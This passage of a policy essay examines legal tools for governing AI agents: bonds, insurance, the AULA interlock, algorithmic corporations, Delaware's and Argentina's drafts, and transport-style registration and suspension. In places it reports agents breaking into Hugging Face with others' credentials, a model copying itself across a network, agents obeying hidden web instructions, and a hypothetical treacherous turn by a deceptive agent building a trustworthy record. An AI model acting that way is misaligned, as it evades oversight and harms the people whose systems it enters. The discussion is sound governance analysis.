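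Deployers can already get limited liability by forming a company to run the agent. A register would have to offer more, perhaps by protecting a large company's other assets without requiring a separate subsidiary for each agent. This could leave victims worse off. Someone harmed by the agent of a company worth $50 million can now try to recover the whole loss from that company. If registration capped the claim at a $10,000 bond, the company could take bigger risks at other people's expense. Werbach wants structures calibrated to risk, which would presumably mean larger bonds for more dangerous agents, but someone would have to estimate the danger before the agent had done anything.

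### Three claims and one bond

Suppose a deployer has completed full registration and posted a $10,000 bond. Its agent malfunctions and places orders the deployer never wanted, and three suppliers lose $5,000 each. The arbitrator named in the Ricardian contract upholds all three claims, so the suppliers are owed $15,000. The table shows three ways of paying them.

| Method | First supplier | Second supplier | Third supplier | Shortfall |
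|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay claims in order of arrival | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Divide the bond equally | $3,333 | $3,333 | $3,333 | $5,000 |
| Add insurance for losses above the bond | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

A smart contract that pays each award as soon as it arrives follows the first method, which favours the supplier whose lawyer acts fastest. Dividing the bond equally is fairer, but the contract must then hold all the money until a deadline for claims has passed. Neither method changes the shortfall, which the suppliers bear if the law limits the deployer's liability to the bond. Otherwise the deployer still owes 5,000 dollars, but the suppliers have to collect it in the ordinary way, and few would pay a lawyer to pierce the corporate veil for 1,667 dollars each.

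The third supplier may have accepted its order because the register showed a bond of 10,000 dollars, even though the first two claims had already used it up. The register should therefore subtract pending claims from the amount it displays and suspend the agent's full registration until the deployer tops up the bond. A public blockchain suits this well because anyone can read the balance.

The arbitrator's authority comes from an agreement, so the procedure works best for suppliers that accepted the contract when they took the order. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* argues that commerce by agents needs a system for handling agreements and disputes, as well as one for payments. The argument is sound, although the association sells arbitration services. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends naming arbitrators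 and standards of evidence in advance, and allowing a cancellation period for valuable orders. A cancellation period might have prevented the suppliers' losses, though the report notes that people can contest or unwind a deal only at human speed. The register would also need a rule that lets strangers claim against the bond.

Bonds are expensive for honest deployers when they must lock up their own money. If capital costs a deployer 8 per cent a year, posting 10,000 dollars for each of 20 agents costs it 16,000 dollars annually. An ordinary surety bond is usually cheaper. A bonding company guarantees the amount for a fee and recovers any payout from the deployer. This arrangement also gives the bonding company a reason to investigate the deployer first, which nobody has when a smart contract holds the deployer's own money.

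### Insuring agents

Insurance could cover larger losses than a bond, but insurers need to know what they are insuring. Werbach expects registration to supply this information and make an insurance market possible. Claims against registered agents would give insurers a record of losses, which they could use to set more accurate premiums. Those premiums would attract more deployers, whose agents would add to the record. Werbach expects this cycle to sustain itself without government mandates.

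*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests that insurers set premiums according to how much agency a system has and which characteristics give it that agency. An agent with wide powers in a sensitive field would cost more to insure unless its deployer added safeguards. The paper compares this to car insurers' campaign for airbags.

Suppose 4 in 100 purchasing agents cause a $5,000 loss each year, but only 1 in 100 do if a person must approve large orders. The expected annual loss per agent is $200 without approval and $50 with it. An insurer that adds 50% for its costs and profit would charge $300 without approval and $75 with it. The deployer would require approval if the extra work cost less than the $225 saved on the premium.

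Businesses appear to want such cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a report by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, in which more than 90 per cent of business leaders said they needed insurance tailored to generative AI. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums for it. These figures measure stated interest rather than sales, and businesses may lose interest once they see the exclusions.

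The harder problem is that many agents can fail at once. If the insurer covers 10,000 of the safer agents, it collects 750,000 dollars a year and expects to pay out 500,000. But if a flawed model update causes a tenth of them to order too much in the same week, the claims come to 5 million dollars, more than six years of premiums. An update can also make one year's losses a poor guide to the next year's.

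The August workshop also proposed "model deployment cards", which AI companies would publish regularly, perhaps every quarter, to report how their models behave in use. The cards could include successful jailbreaks, attempts by agents to escape and signs of collusion between agents. Auditors or regulators might see figures that the public does not. Hadfield and colleagues hope that if one company publishes cards, the rest will feel pressure to do the same. Quarterly figures would help an insurer set premiums, but they would arrive too late to stop an incident. For example, a card for the quarter ending 30 June 2026 could have mentioned OpenAI's alert of 27 June, but the agents reached Hugging Face within two weeks of that alert.

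Insurers must also decide which claims to pay. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) criticises existing remedies as slow and subjective because they depend on human review, and warns that a misbehaving agent may alter its own records. It proposes that providers register specific promises about what their agents will not do, such as delete a database without approval. A promise like this is relatively easy to check against a reliable log, but somebody would still have to judge whether an agent had kept a promise to choose good translators.

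### Blocking an order before it goes out

Bonds and insurance pay for losses after they happen. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026, is designed to stop an unauthorised action before the agent completes it.

Under AULA, the small firm whose purchasing agent may spend up to 500 euros records that limit in a mandate that both people and software can read. A separate program, the legal interlock, compares each action with the mandate and with any contract between the parties. It can allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to the system that holds the firm's full legal records. The interlock would deny an order for 5,000 euros or escalate it to the owner, depending on what the mandate said about larger purchases. The supplier's interlock could also check the order.

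Some payment systems already check spending limits. AULA's mandates can also contain broader standards, such as a duty to act in good faith. Checking a spending limit always produces the same answer, but judging good faith requires a second program to interpret the words, and that program can be wrong. The mandate can send doubtful cases to a person, but this could overwhelm them. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 5 per cent go to its owner, the owner must make 100 decisions a day.

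AULA's public registry shows that an agent has an identified person behind it and whether that person's authorisation is still in force. The registrar keeps the person's identity, and the public registry contains no names. The registrar can also refuse to register new agents for someone whose earlier agents it has struck off. ERC-8004, the open blockchain register, has no way to do this.

When the firm revokes an agent's authority, the revocation also cancels the credentials of every sub-agent that derived its authority from that agent. But a supplier that has lost contact with the system may keep accepting a credential until it expires, so one that lasts 24 hours could expose the firm to another day of orders. The firm might have to honour those orders. Blycha and colleagues note that revocation does not by itself end ostensible authority for someone who has not heard about it.

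Two companies could adopt AULA by contract, without legislation, but its designers want governments to make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. That would probably benefit Nooriam, the company that developed the protocols and currently maintains them.

The designers have not yet published results showing that AULA reduces harm, though simulations are under way. The closest evidence they cite is a study by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who placed a rule-checking program between users and four leading AI models that gave advice on public services. The program improved every model's scores across about 12,600 responses. But the models answered only single questions, and the researchers excluded agents from their recommendations.

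### Who would register voluntarily?

Under all these proposals, as under the AI AGENT Act, the deployers who most need oversight have the least reason to register. The proposals' supporters can answer that a deployer's decision not to register is informative.

Suppose a supplier loses an average of 2 euros per order from careful deployers' agents, 10 from ordinary ones and 60 from reckless ones. If it receives equal numbers of each and cannot tell them apart, it must add 24 euros to every order to cover its losses. Careful deployers can avoid most of that charge by registering and proving their record. The average loss on the remaining orders then rises to 35 euros, which gives ordinary deployers a reason to register too. Once they do, only reckless deployers remain unregistered, and the supplier can charge them 60 euros per order or turn them away. This process requires no new law and no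 investigation by the supplier.

Some evidence suggests that businesses would reward registration. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts, and quote a former Morgan Stanley executive who said there were "no agreed standards yet for how a bank verifies an agent". A deployer whose customers want help with their banking would have good reason to join a register that banks accepted. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* similarly predicts that some providers will insure their agents to win corporate customers.

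The argument assumes that registration separates careful deployers from reckless ones. A basic identifier does not, because reckless deployers can get one too and, as with TRUSTe's privacy seals, may gain the most from it. A bond is better evidence of care because a reckless deployer expects to lose it. Insurance, by contrast, can appeal most to deployers who expect many claims. If the insurer cannot identify them, it has to raise everyone's premium, and careful deployers may leave.

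Honest deployers' concerns about privacy and cost are easier to address. A pseudonym lets a firm register without showing competitors what it buys, and optional checks let small purchases go through without paperwork. A registry could make the basic tier free, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt did with the certificates that websites need for encryption. But fraudsters object to the disclosure that follows a complaint, and a registry can't remove that without defeating its purpose.

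Chan and colleagues describe another limit in their *Infrastructure* paper. Providers have an incentive to seek certification because counterparties prefer certified agents, but this incentive is weaker where many users modify and deploy their own agents. Someone who runs a modified open-weight model at home has no product to sell and may not care about their reputation.

Refusing unregistered agents works only when they need somebody's consent, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not ask for it. Blycha and colleagues also cite an October 2026 experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers in a small network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. Such copies would have no registered principal and no bond. AULA would refuse them when they tried to buy something from a participating business,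 but it could not keep them out of a poorly protected computer.

People harmed by unregistered agents would therefore get nothing from other deployers' bonds. A compensation fund could pay them, as funds in many countries pay the victims of uninsured drivers. Insured drivers bear much of the cost of those funds and cannot easily avoid it, because the law requires them to have insurance. But if a voluntary register charged its members for damage done by unregistered agents, some would leave.

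## Algorithmic corporations and legal personality for agents

Werbach would limit the liability of deployers who register their agents. *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, goes further by proposing algorithmic corporations, or A-corps, which people would own and AI agents would manage. An A-corp would have legal personality, so the law could penalise the company as well as the people behind it. Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill on companies run by AI, and Delaware has a draft of its own.

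### Which agent did it?

The paper opens with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI agent speed up her home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out small, cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI visits because her network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. The small agents no longer exist. A copy that approved the connection appears in the logs, but nobody admits to having run it.

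Thin identity is the link from an agent's action to a human. It would show whether the copy was working for the user, an outside service or a criminal. Most of the credentials and registers described so far are meant to establish it.

Thick identity means telling apart agents that have stable goals of their own, however many copies or models each agent consists of. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs it because even a careful owner cannot foresee everything an agent will do. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law may hold the company liable, but it also punishes the employee, who could have chosen not to commit the crime. Arbel and colleagues want a similar way to put pressure on agents. For this, agents need only change course when an action would make their goals harder to reach. They don't need to be conscious or fear punishment.

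Legal penalties have to reach the right agent to deter it. Suppose the police always blame Anna for what her twin sister Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If the twins share all their goals, Anna can give Betty her money before a court seizes it, and they lose nothing. The 17 copies could be one agent or 17, depending on whether they pursue the same goals. Nobody can yet reliably determine a model's goals from its internal workings.

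### How an algorithmic corporation would work

An A-corp would operate roughly as follows:

1. A human owner forms the corporation and gives it money. A public register records the owner, an identification number and the public key that others use to check the corporation's signatures. A change of owner takes effect only when the register records it.
2. The owner gives an AI manager the corporation's secret key. The manager can now spend its money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
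3. The manager issues tokens with narrower powers to other agents. One may inspect network settings without changing them, and another may spend up to 100 dollars. The manager can revoke a token or let it expire.
4. A supplier that receives an order checks the signature against the register. The register can also show the agent's spending limit, so an order above the limit fails the check.
5. If the corporation breaks a contract or causes harm, the injured party sues it, and a court can take its assets.

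Every legally valid act needs the corporation's digital certificate, and every act that carries the certificate binds the corporation, even if a sub-agent misunderstood its instructions. This would make the order for 5,000 euros easier to resolve. If the register showed a limit of 500, the supplier would know not to ship. If it showed 5,000, the corporation would have to pay, and the supplier would not need to prove ostensible authority. The rule is hard on a corporation whose key is stolen, or whose manager obeys instructions hidden in a web page, because it must honour those orders too.

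The certificate is less useful when the harm does not arise from a contract. A supplier can ask for one, but in the paper's story an agent could connect to the defence contractor's network without showing a certificate or signing anything. According to the paper, the corporation has legally done nothing without its certificate, and this rule could help it deny responsibility for the intrusion. Investigators might still find the corporation through something it did sign, such as a payment to a service that mapped the routers.

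Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary use of A-corps would not be enough, because accident victims do not choose whom they deal with and some businesses would rather not ask who their customers are. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to take public-facing actions through an A-corp and businesses to check credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

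They are less clear about privacy. They compare the credential to a payment card, which lets a shop take payment while the bank keeps the customer's details. But if the public can read the ownership records, a shop could use the corporation's number to look up its owner.

### Would an A-corp respond to liability?

A recorded owner provides thin identity. The argument that A-corps would also provide thick identity has four premises:

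1. Agents need resources, especially computing power, to achieve their goals.
2. A-corps will hold those resources.
3. AI managers will therefore share control only with agents they trust to pursue the same goals.
4. Each corporation will come to act like a single agent with stable goals, and will take precautions to avoid losing its assets in court.

This argument is attractive because no official has to decide how many agents a swarm contains. The managers would work that out themselves, because they would lose money if they got it wrong.

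Agents need resources, at minimum a computer to run on, but they can use resources without owning them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's credentials and ran on computing power that OpenAI provided. Seizing a corporation's money would put little pressure on agents that can get resources elsewhere.

Whether A-corps would hold the resources depends on who else will sell to agents. The paper expects computing companies to prefer A-corps as customers because contracts with them are enforceable. A seller that takes payment in advance has less reason to prefer them. Hadfield and colleagues warn that agents shut out of ordinary finance might turn to cryptocurrency. They suggest that developers train models to refuse it unless a human explicitly tells them to use it, but someone with an open-weight model could undo that training.

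The paper acknowledges in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the managers' might also take all the corporation's assets as dividends and close it. It suggests that owners of successful A-corps could instead let agents spend some of the money on the agents' own goals, much like a salary. This would give the agents more to lose, but an owner would probably agree only if it increased profits.

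The paper illustrates how managers would guard control with the example of a manager whose task is to book a flight to Istanbul. A copy of the manager, with instructions to book a flight to Copenhagen, asks for access. The manager might let the copy compare the prices of cars to the airport, and give it more authority if it proved reliable. But the manager could misjudge the copy. In the Hugging Face case, many agents accepted assignments from an agent that nobody had authorised to direct them, which shows that agents do not always check who is giving them work. Those agents had no assets of their own at risk, so the case does not show how A-corp managers would behave.

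If managers do choose badly, the paper relies on selection, in which agents with conflicting goals waste the corporation's money until it fails and better-run corporations survive. This is plausible, but this kind of selection favors corporations that make money. A corporation that defrauds customers without getting caught will also survive, and one that fails may have hurt people first.

Some evidence supports the premise that A-corps would respond to liability. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which real language models adjust their behaviour when the expected penalties change. Responding to liability is harder for an agent managing a company, because it has to notice the legal risk itself while doing other work. It must also expect to be caught and have enough to lose.

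### A corporation with 20,000 dollars

Suppose an A-corp with assets of $20,000 delivers meals by drone. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a faulty battery will burn down a warehouse and cause $1 million of damage. A battery-monitoring service costs $3,000 a year and would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000. The corporation ought to buy the service, because it would reduce the expected damage from $10,000 a year to $1,000.

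The corporation can lose only what it has, however. The table shows its expected loss each year at three levels of assets.

| Assets a court can take | Loss without monitoring | Loss with monitoring | Saving from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $200 | $20 | $180 |
| $400,000 | $4,000 | $400 | $3,600 |
| $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |

With 20,000 dollars in assets, the corporation would spend 3,000 dollars to save 180, so a manager that considered only the corporation's assets would not buy the service. The corporation would need about 333,000 dollars for the service to pay for itself. If the fire happens when it has only 20,000 dollars, the warehouse's owner recovers 2 per cent of the loss.

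The paper's argument about resources suggests a partial answer. If a judgment closed the business, a manager that expected the corporation to earn good profits for many years would lose those profits as well as the 20,000 dollars. If it valued the future profits at 400,000 dollars, it would buy the monitoring. Liability would have much less effect on a corporation set up for a single short job, or one already close to bankruptcy.

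Arbel and colleagues nevertheless favour limited liability. They argue that it would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented deters nobody. But the drone company's owner could have prevented this harm by insisting on the monitoring service or contributing more money. Liability can also discourage people from starting a business that does more harm than good. If the drone company earns 5,000 dollars a year before accidents and causes an average of 10,000 dollars of damage a year, it should probably not exist. Under limited liability, the company still looks profitable because it expects to pay only 200 dollars of that damage.

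The paper points out that owners would still be liable for their own negligence, and that courts can pierce the corporate veil if a corporation has too little capital. Courts are often reluctant to do so. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 case the paper cites, a New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not let an injured pedestrian reach his personal assets. Someone could similarly split 1 million dollars evenly among 50 drone companies and risk only 20,000 dollars in any one accident.

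Hadfield and colleagues warn that people could use an agent's legal personality to avoid their own liability in this way. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and capital requirements would make it expensive to create many A-corps, but they do not propose a minimum amount of capital. They also list catastrophic one-off harms among the objections they will address, but never do so. The bonds and insurance described in the previous section could help if the law required them. Arbel and colleagues say they are open to expanding owners' liability, or even making it unlimited, if experience shows that this is needed.

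### Legal personality without a human representative

Hadfield and colleagues see some advantages in legal personality for agents. It would let lawmakers impose duties and taxes on agents, and businesses may not want to deal with a company run by agents unless they can sue it. Lawmakers could grant some rights without granting all of them. They also point out that accountability may not require legal personality for agents, because tort law, property law and the legal personality of ordinary companies can already provide it. They leave aside whether agents might deserve legal personality for their own wellbeing.

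Rajagopalan argues that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient. In her abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduces, she writes that on its own it would provide "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". That means a lawsuit could name the agent, but there would be nobody to question, no money to collect and no way to stop it. She cites two thousand years of precedents in which the law gave personality to Roman associations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers, but always with human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. For example, a Hindu idol can own a temple's land, but a human manager looks after it.

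An A-corp does better than the bare legal personality Rajagopalan criticises, because it has a known human owner and some assets. Its main weakness is that a court can dissolve the corporation and take its money without stopping software that runs on somebody else's computer. The owner may also know too little about what the agents did for questioning to reveal much.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

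More than 2 million companies have their legal home in Delaware. A draft law there, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage and a single owner, called the member, would fund. AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which the state supervises selected companies and can exempt them from some rules. Each test in the sandbox could last up to 24 months.

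The draft goes further than the A-corp proposal in supplying what Rajagopalan finds missing.

| What she finds missing | A-corp | Delaware draft |
|---|---|---|
| A representative | A human owner in a public register | A registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware, and an individual who can act for the member |
| Assets | Whatever the owner contributes | At least a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State |
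| A way to stop | A court can take the assets and close the corporation | The Secretary of State can suspend the test and order the AIC dissolved, and applicants must swear that they can shut down the agent |

Before doing business, an AIC must tell the other party who its member is, that the member has some protection from liability, and how to complain. The draft lets AICs conduct tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an organisation. Read literally, that would stop them from selling to individual consumers. The warehouse's owner would get no notice because they never dealt with the drone company, but they could find the member in public records after learning which AIC was responsible.

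The draft also presumes that an agent intended the consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. In the Hugging Face case, it was unclear whether the agents' conduct could count as intentional. The presumption would help with that problem under the new Delaware law, but it could not change the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The member is not liable for the AIC's acts merely because the AIC served as the member's instrument or agent, provided the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. To be adequately capitalised, the AIC must have enough capital for its type of business, be able to pay its debts as they fall due, hold the minimum amount in cash or similar assets, and have total assets that exceed its liabilities plus that minimum. The member loses the protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it knew or should have known that the AIC was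 doing business outside its stated purpose.

Suppose the minimum is 10,000 dollars. The drone company's 20,000 dollars might satisfy the numerical tests before the fire, though a court could decide that a business that can burn down warehouses needs more. After the fire, the company owes 1 million dollars, so it needs assets of more than 1,010,000 dollars to be adequately capitalised again. The draft requires the member to contribute enough to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this duty would require the member to pay another 990,000 dollars.

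Another section says that a member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. The two sections seem to conflict, and lawmakers would need to say which prevails. The warehouse's owner can recover everything if the duty to contribute prevails and the member has the money, but may recover only 20,000 dollars if the protection prevails.

The choice also affects whether anyone joins the sandbox. The principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would apply in order to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. In a July post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, Jenkins (2026) noted that another commentator, Ann Lipton, doubted whether the AIC would provide the intended protection. Jenkins raised a more basic objection, asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the hostile AI in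 the *Terminator* films.

The proposal's defenders say that businesses will use autonomous agents whether or not the law provides for them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that this activity will move offshore and onto anonymous networks if agents have no supervised legal form. A temporary test would also give lawmakers evidence before they made the rules permanent.

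But the supervisors would have mixed incentives. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, would run the sandbox and chair the committee that admits companies. Norm Ai, whose chief executive is John Nay, leads the partnership developing the sandbox. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* criticises this arrangement. Delaware also earns more than $2 billion a year from companies' taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new kind of company could add to this. The committee's decisions on admission and suspension could not be appealed, and the records it received would not be public.

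The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, discussed in *How to Count AIs*, takes the opposite position and wants to ban algorithms from running businesses. LoPucki thinks such businesses would be useful mostly for crime and could move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that the United States could enforce its standards by controlling access to its markets and computing power. That would probably need federal action, because Delaware cannot set conditions of access for the whole country.

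Delaware's draft has no bill number or sponsor, and state representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. On 26 October, James Comer, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked the state's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reported that Delaware was still considering the law on 19 November.

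### Argentina's automated companies

El Cronista reports that Argentina's existing law requires a company to have people or organisations behind it. The government's preliminary draft of a new company law, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), keeps part of this principle. Its first article defines a company as one or more persons who commit to contributing to a lawful activity. AI agents could therefore run the business, but someone else would have to found it.

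The government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, describes the main rules. Under Article 14, an automated company must declare in its charter that it is automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. The company must pay from its own assets for harm that its agents cause.

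The post supports the liability rule but argues that victims will struggle to use it, because the bill does not provide for the disclosure of owners, a register of agents' credentials or digital keys. An automated company would presumably still appear in ordinary company records, but those records would not show which company an agent belonged to if it broke into a computer without giving a name. An A-corp's keys would not help either if the agent signed nothing.

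A separate bill on the website of Argentina's lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, pairs automated companies with more safeguards. Its summary includes identification of the real owners, human responsibility and protection for third parties. The government's bill was still before Congress in late August, according to Hadfield and colleagues.

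### Could A-corps give AI too much power?

After President Javier Milei defended the Argentine bill in the *Financial Times*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal personality would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The CLS Blue Sky Blog replies that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registered companies with known assets are easier to control than anonymous agents. This argument is persuasive if the same agents would otherwise operate unregistered, but less so if legal personality lets agents run many businesses that humans would have run.

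An AI agent might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop obeying, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. An A-corp might help such an agent by giving it a lawful way to build wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that a court can see and seize a registered corporation's wealth, and that lawful profits would make crime less attractive. They also expect other A-corps to defend a legal order that benefits them.

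These replies work better against an agent that breaks the law early than against one that waits until it is rich, because a court would have no reason to seize the second agent's assets before then. Other A-corps might not resist such an agent if their managers were copies of the same model with the same hidden goals. The paper suggests that lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring AI companies to train their models in different ways. It also suggests licences that would let an A-corp grow as it built up a record of trustworthy behaviour, but a deceptive agent would have a strong incentive to build up such a record.

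Humans could also lose control gradually, without any agent breaking the law. If A-corps outperform other companies, they may come to run much of the economy. The paper argues that without A-corps, the profits from automation might go to a few AI companies, whereas governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also ban AI management in critical sectors. A-corps would still have human owners, so the profits would not necessarily pass to AI. But an owner who depended on an A-corp for income and did not understand how it worked might be unwilling to interfere with it.

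The political remedies also depend on when voters use them. While humans still run power stations, a government can fairly easily refuse to let AI take over. Reversing course would be much harder after the human managers had left and A-corps were paying a large share of the country's taxes. Delaware's draft law would force lawmakers to reconsider early, because it would expire after 36 months unless they extended it.

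## Registration and licensing on the model of aircraft, ships and vehicles

A court that dissolved an A-corp might not stop its agents. Transport regulators can act more directly, by grounding an aircraft or detaining a ship, and they usually know who owns it. Shruti Rajagopalan wants to govern agents with similar rules. She found that five liability doctrines all fail when nobody can identify an agent's developer or deployer. Her abstract on Marginal Revolution draws on the law of aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers (companies that move goods or people by road).

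### Rajagopalan's six layers

Rajagopalan proposes six layers of rules. The table pairs them with close matches from existing transport law, though she may pair some differently.

| Layer | What it would do for agents | Similar rule in transport | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Record who answers for the agent | National registers list the owner of each aircraft | Victims and officials have nobody to contact |
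| Identification | Make the agent show its registered identifier when it acts | Most US drones must broadcast an identifying signal | Nobody can match an action to an entry |
| Verification | Confirm that the identifier is genuine and the entry still valid | Customers can look up whether a US trucking company may operate | A forged or cancelled identifier works as well as a valid one |
| Financial responsibility | Ensure that there is money for victims | Large trucks carrying freight for hire between US states need at least $750,000 of liability cover | Victims win in court but go unpaid |
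| Lifecycle traceability | Keep the agent's history through updates and sales | A ship's identification number stays the same when its name, owner or flag changes | An operator can drop a bad record |
| Suspension | Let an authority halt the activity | California can suspend permits for driverless cars | A dangerous agent keeps running although everyone knows whose it is |

In passages that Pearson cites, Rajagopalan explains that registration shows who is responsible for an agent, and identification discloses this to the parties deciding whether to deal with it. For example, an aircraft could be properly registered, but without a number on its tail, people couldn't identify it in a report.

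The full set of rules would be excessive for an agent that only summarises articles. Transport law exempts small risks. For example, Americans need not register a drone of up to 250 grams that they fly for fun. Rajagopalan's financial requirement would apply before an agent could hold a wallet, carry out transactions or create material financial exposure. The amount required would depend on what the agent may do.

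She also borrows from the law on arresting ships. A creditor can sue a ship itself and have a court sell it, even if the owner is insolvent, unknown or out of reach. This works because a ship is valuable and its owner cannot quickly replace it. A copy of an agent's software would fetch almost nothing at auction, so a court would have to seize something scarcer, such as a bond, the money in a wallet or prepaid computing time.

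For larger losses, Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (2026) proposes a mutual risk pool for each industry, modelled on the Protection and Indemnity Clubs that shipowners established in 1855. Members insure one another, which gives them a reason to insist on good safety practices. If 1,000 clinics each pay 500 euros into a pool and claims come to 800,000 euros, the pool collects another 300 euros from each. But pooling, like ordinary insurance, works badly when one defect makes many agents fail at once, as Claudio Zucca notes in his abstract on Legal Theory Blog. If a flawed model update instead makes 100 clinics liable for 50,000 euros each, every clinic in the pool must pay another 4,500 euros.

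### Could the police use drones' signals?

The United States already uses an identification layer for drones. Since March 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has fully enforced its rule on Remote ID, a radio signal that most registered drones must broadcast. The signal gives an identifying number and the position of the drone and its operator. People nearby can receive it with a suitable phone, but it does not contain the operator's name, so the police need the registration record to find it.

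Three months later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked whether the police could use the system. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that the FAA had few resources to help state, local and tribal police, and no plan or timeline for giving them access to the data they needed. Groups representing these forces said the FAA had not told them how to use Remote ID. GAO's *Drones take flight so do concerns about safety* adds that local police may lack the equipment to read the signal, although finding the operator is one of their biggest problems with unauthorised drones.

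The FAA has since acted on police access to registration data, according to GAO, but a recommendation about an app from the Department of Homeland Security remains open. Drone News Africa's *FAA launches interface to counter unauthorised drones* (2026) reported in March that authorised agencies could now use DiSCVR, a system that combines information about drones flying in an area. The FAA and the department plan to offer it through 78 fusion centres, where federal and local agencies share intelligence. Autonomy Global's *DiSCVR* reports that the system is active at 25 centres.

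Knowing who owns a drone does not entitle an official to bring it down. According to GAO, Congress separately authorised certain federal bodies, in a defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, to act against drones that pose a credible threat to places such as airports.

An agent's identifier would be easier to read than a radio signal, since the receiving computer could log it automatically. But the delay over drones came largely from problems beyond the signal itself, such as access to records, equipment and training. A register of agents would have the same problem if a police officer or supplier who had an identifier did not know where to send it.

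### A duty to check

The FAA's system relies on officials to look up a drone's registration, whereas Hadfield would give much of the checking to businesses. Commercial buyers of AI models would have to check that the models are registered or face penalties, and counterparties would have a similar duty to check agents. A government could then enforce registration without searching for every unregistered agent, because a provider that failed to register would lose customers.

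The duty would also reach foreign developers, because even if a government cannot punish a company abroad, it can penalise a local bank that buys the company's unregistered model. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check an open-weight model that it downloads and uses only internally.

Rajagopalan would let businesses refuse an unregistered agent, but not necessarily require them to. She writes that an agent that cannot show a registration is, like a stateless ship, "presumptively unlawful, and every compliant provider may refuse it". A warship may board a vessel reasonably suspected of being stateless.

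Permission to refuse unregistered agents is weaker than a duty to refuse them, particularly for a business that profits from them. Pearson suggests that anyone who deals with such an agent could become liable for its conduct. That might be unfair to the garden-supply shop described in the section on the AI AGENT Act, because the shop may mistake an agent using a browser for an ordinary customer. A fairer rule would penalise a business only if it skipped a check it could reasonably have made. Lawmakers could also start with cloud companies and payment providers, which already collect information about their customers. Pearson thinks computing is the clearest place to begin because an agent cannot run without it.

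However, an agent may need only one provider that doesn't check. If each cloud company has a 5 per cent chance of failing to check, an agent that tries 50 of them has about a 92 per cent chance of getting a computer. Refusal works better against an agent that needs many suppliers, such as a purchasing agent, because it loses a deal each time a supplier turns it away.

### Switching off a registered agent

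If businesses have to check the register, suspending an entry can work as an off switch. Suppose the small firm's purchasing agent keeps exceeding its spending limit and the firm does nothing. A suspension could then work as follows:

1. After complaints from two suppliers, the authority marks the agent's entry as suspended and tells the firm why.
2. The payment company checks the entry before the next payment and refuses it. The agent may still be able to order on credit.
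3. The company that supplies the underlying model checks the entry when the agent next sends it a request, and declines to answer. The agent can no longer plan its next step.
4. The cloud company stops the running process and saves its logs and memory for investigators.
5. Shopping platforms and suppliers reject logins and orders that carry the suspended identifier, including those from copies of the agent on other computers.
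6. The firm corrects the fault and asks the authority to restore the entry, or appeals.

How quickly an agent stops after losing its registration depends on how often the companies check its status. Hadfield suggests that buyers may need to verify a model's status each time they send it a request. If the same rule applied to agents, an agent that used its model every ten seconds would stop within about ten seconds. If the companies checked only once a day, it could keep placing orders until the next day.

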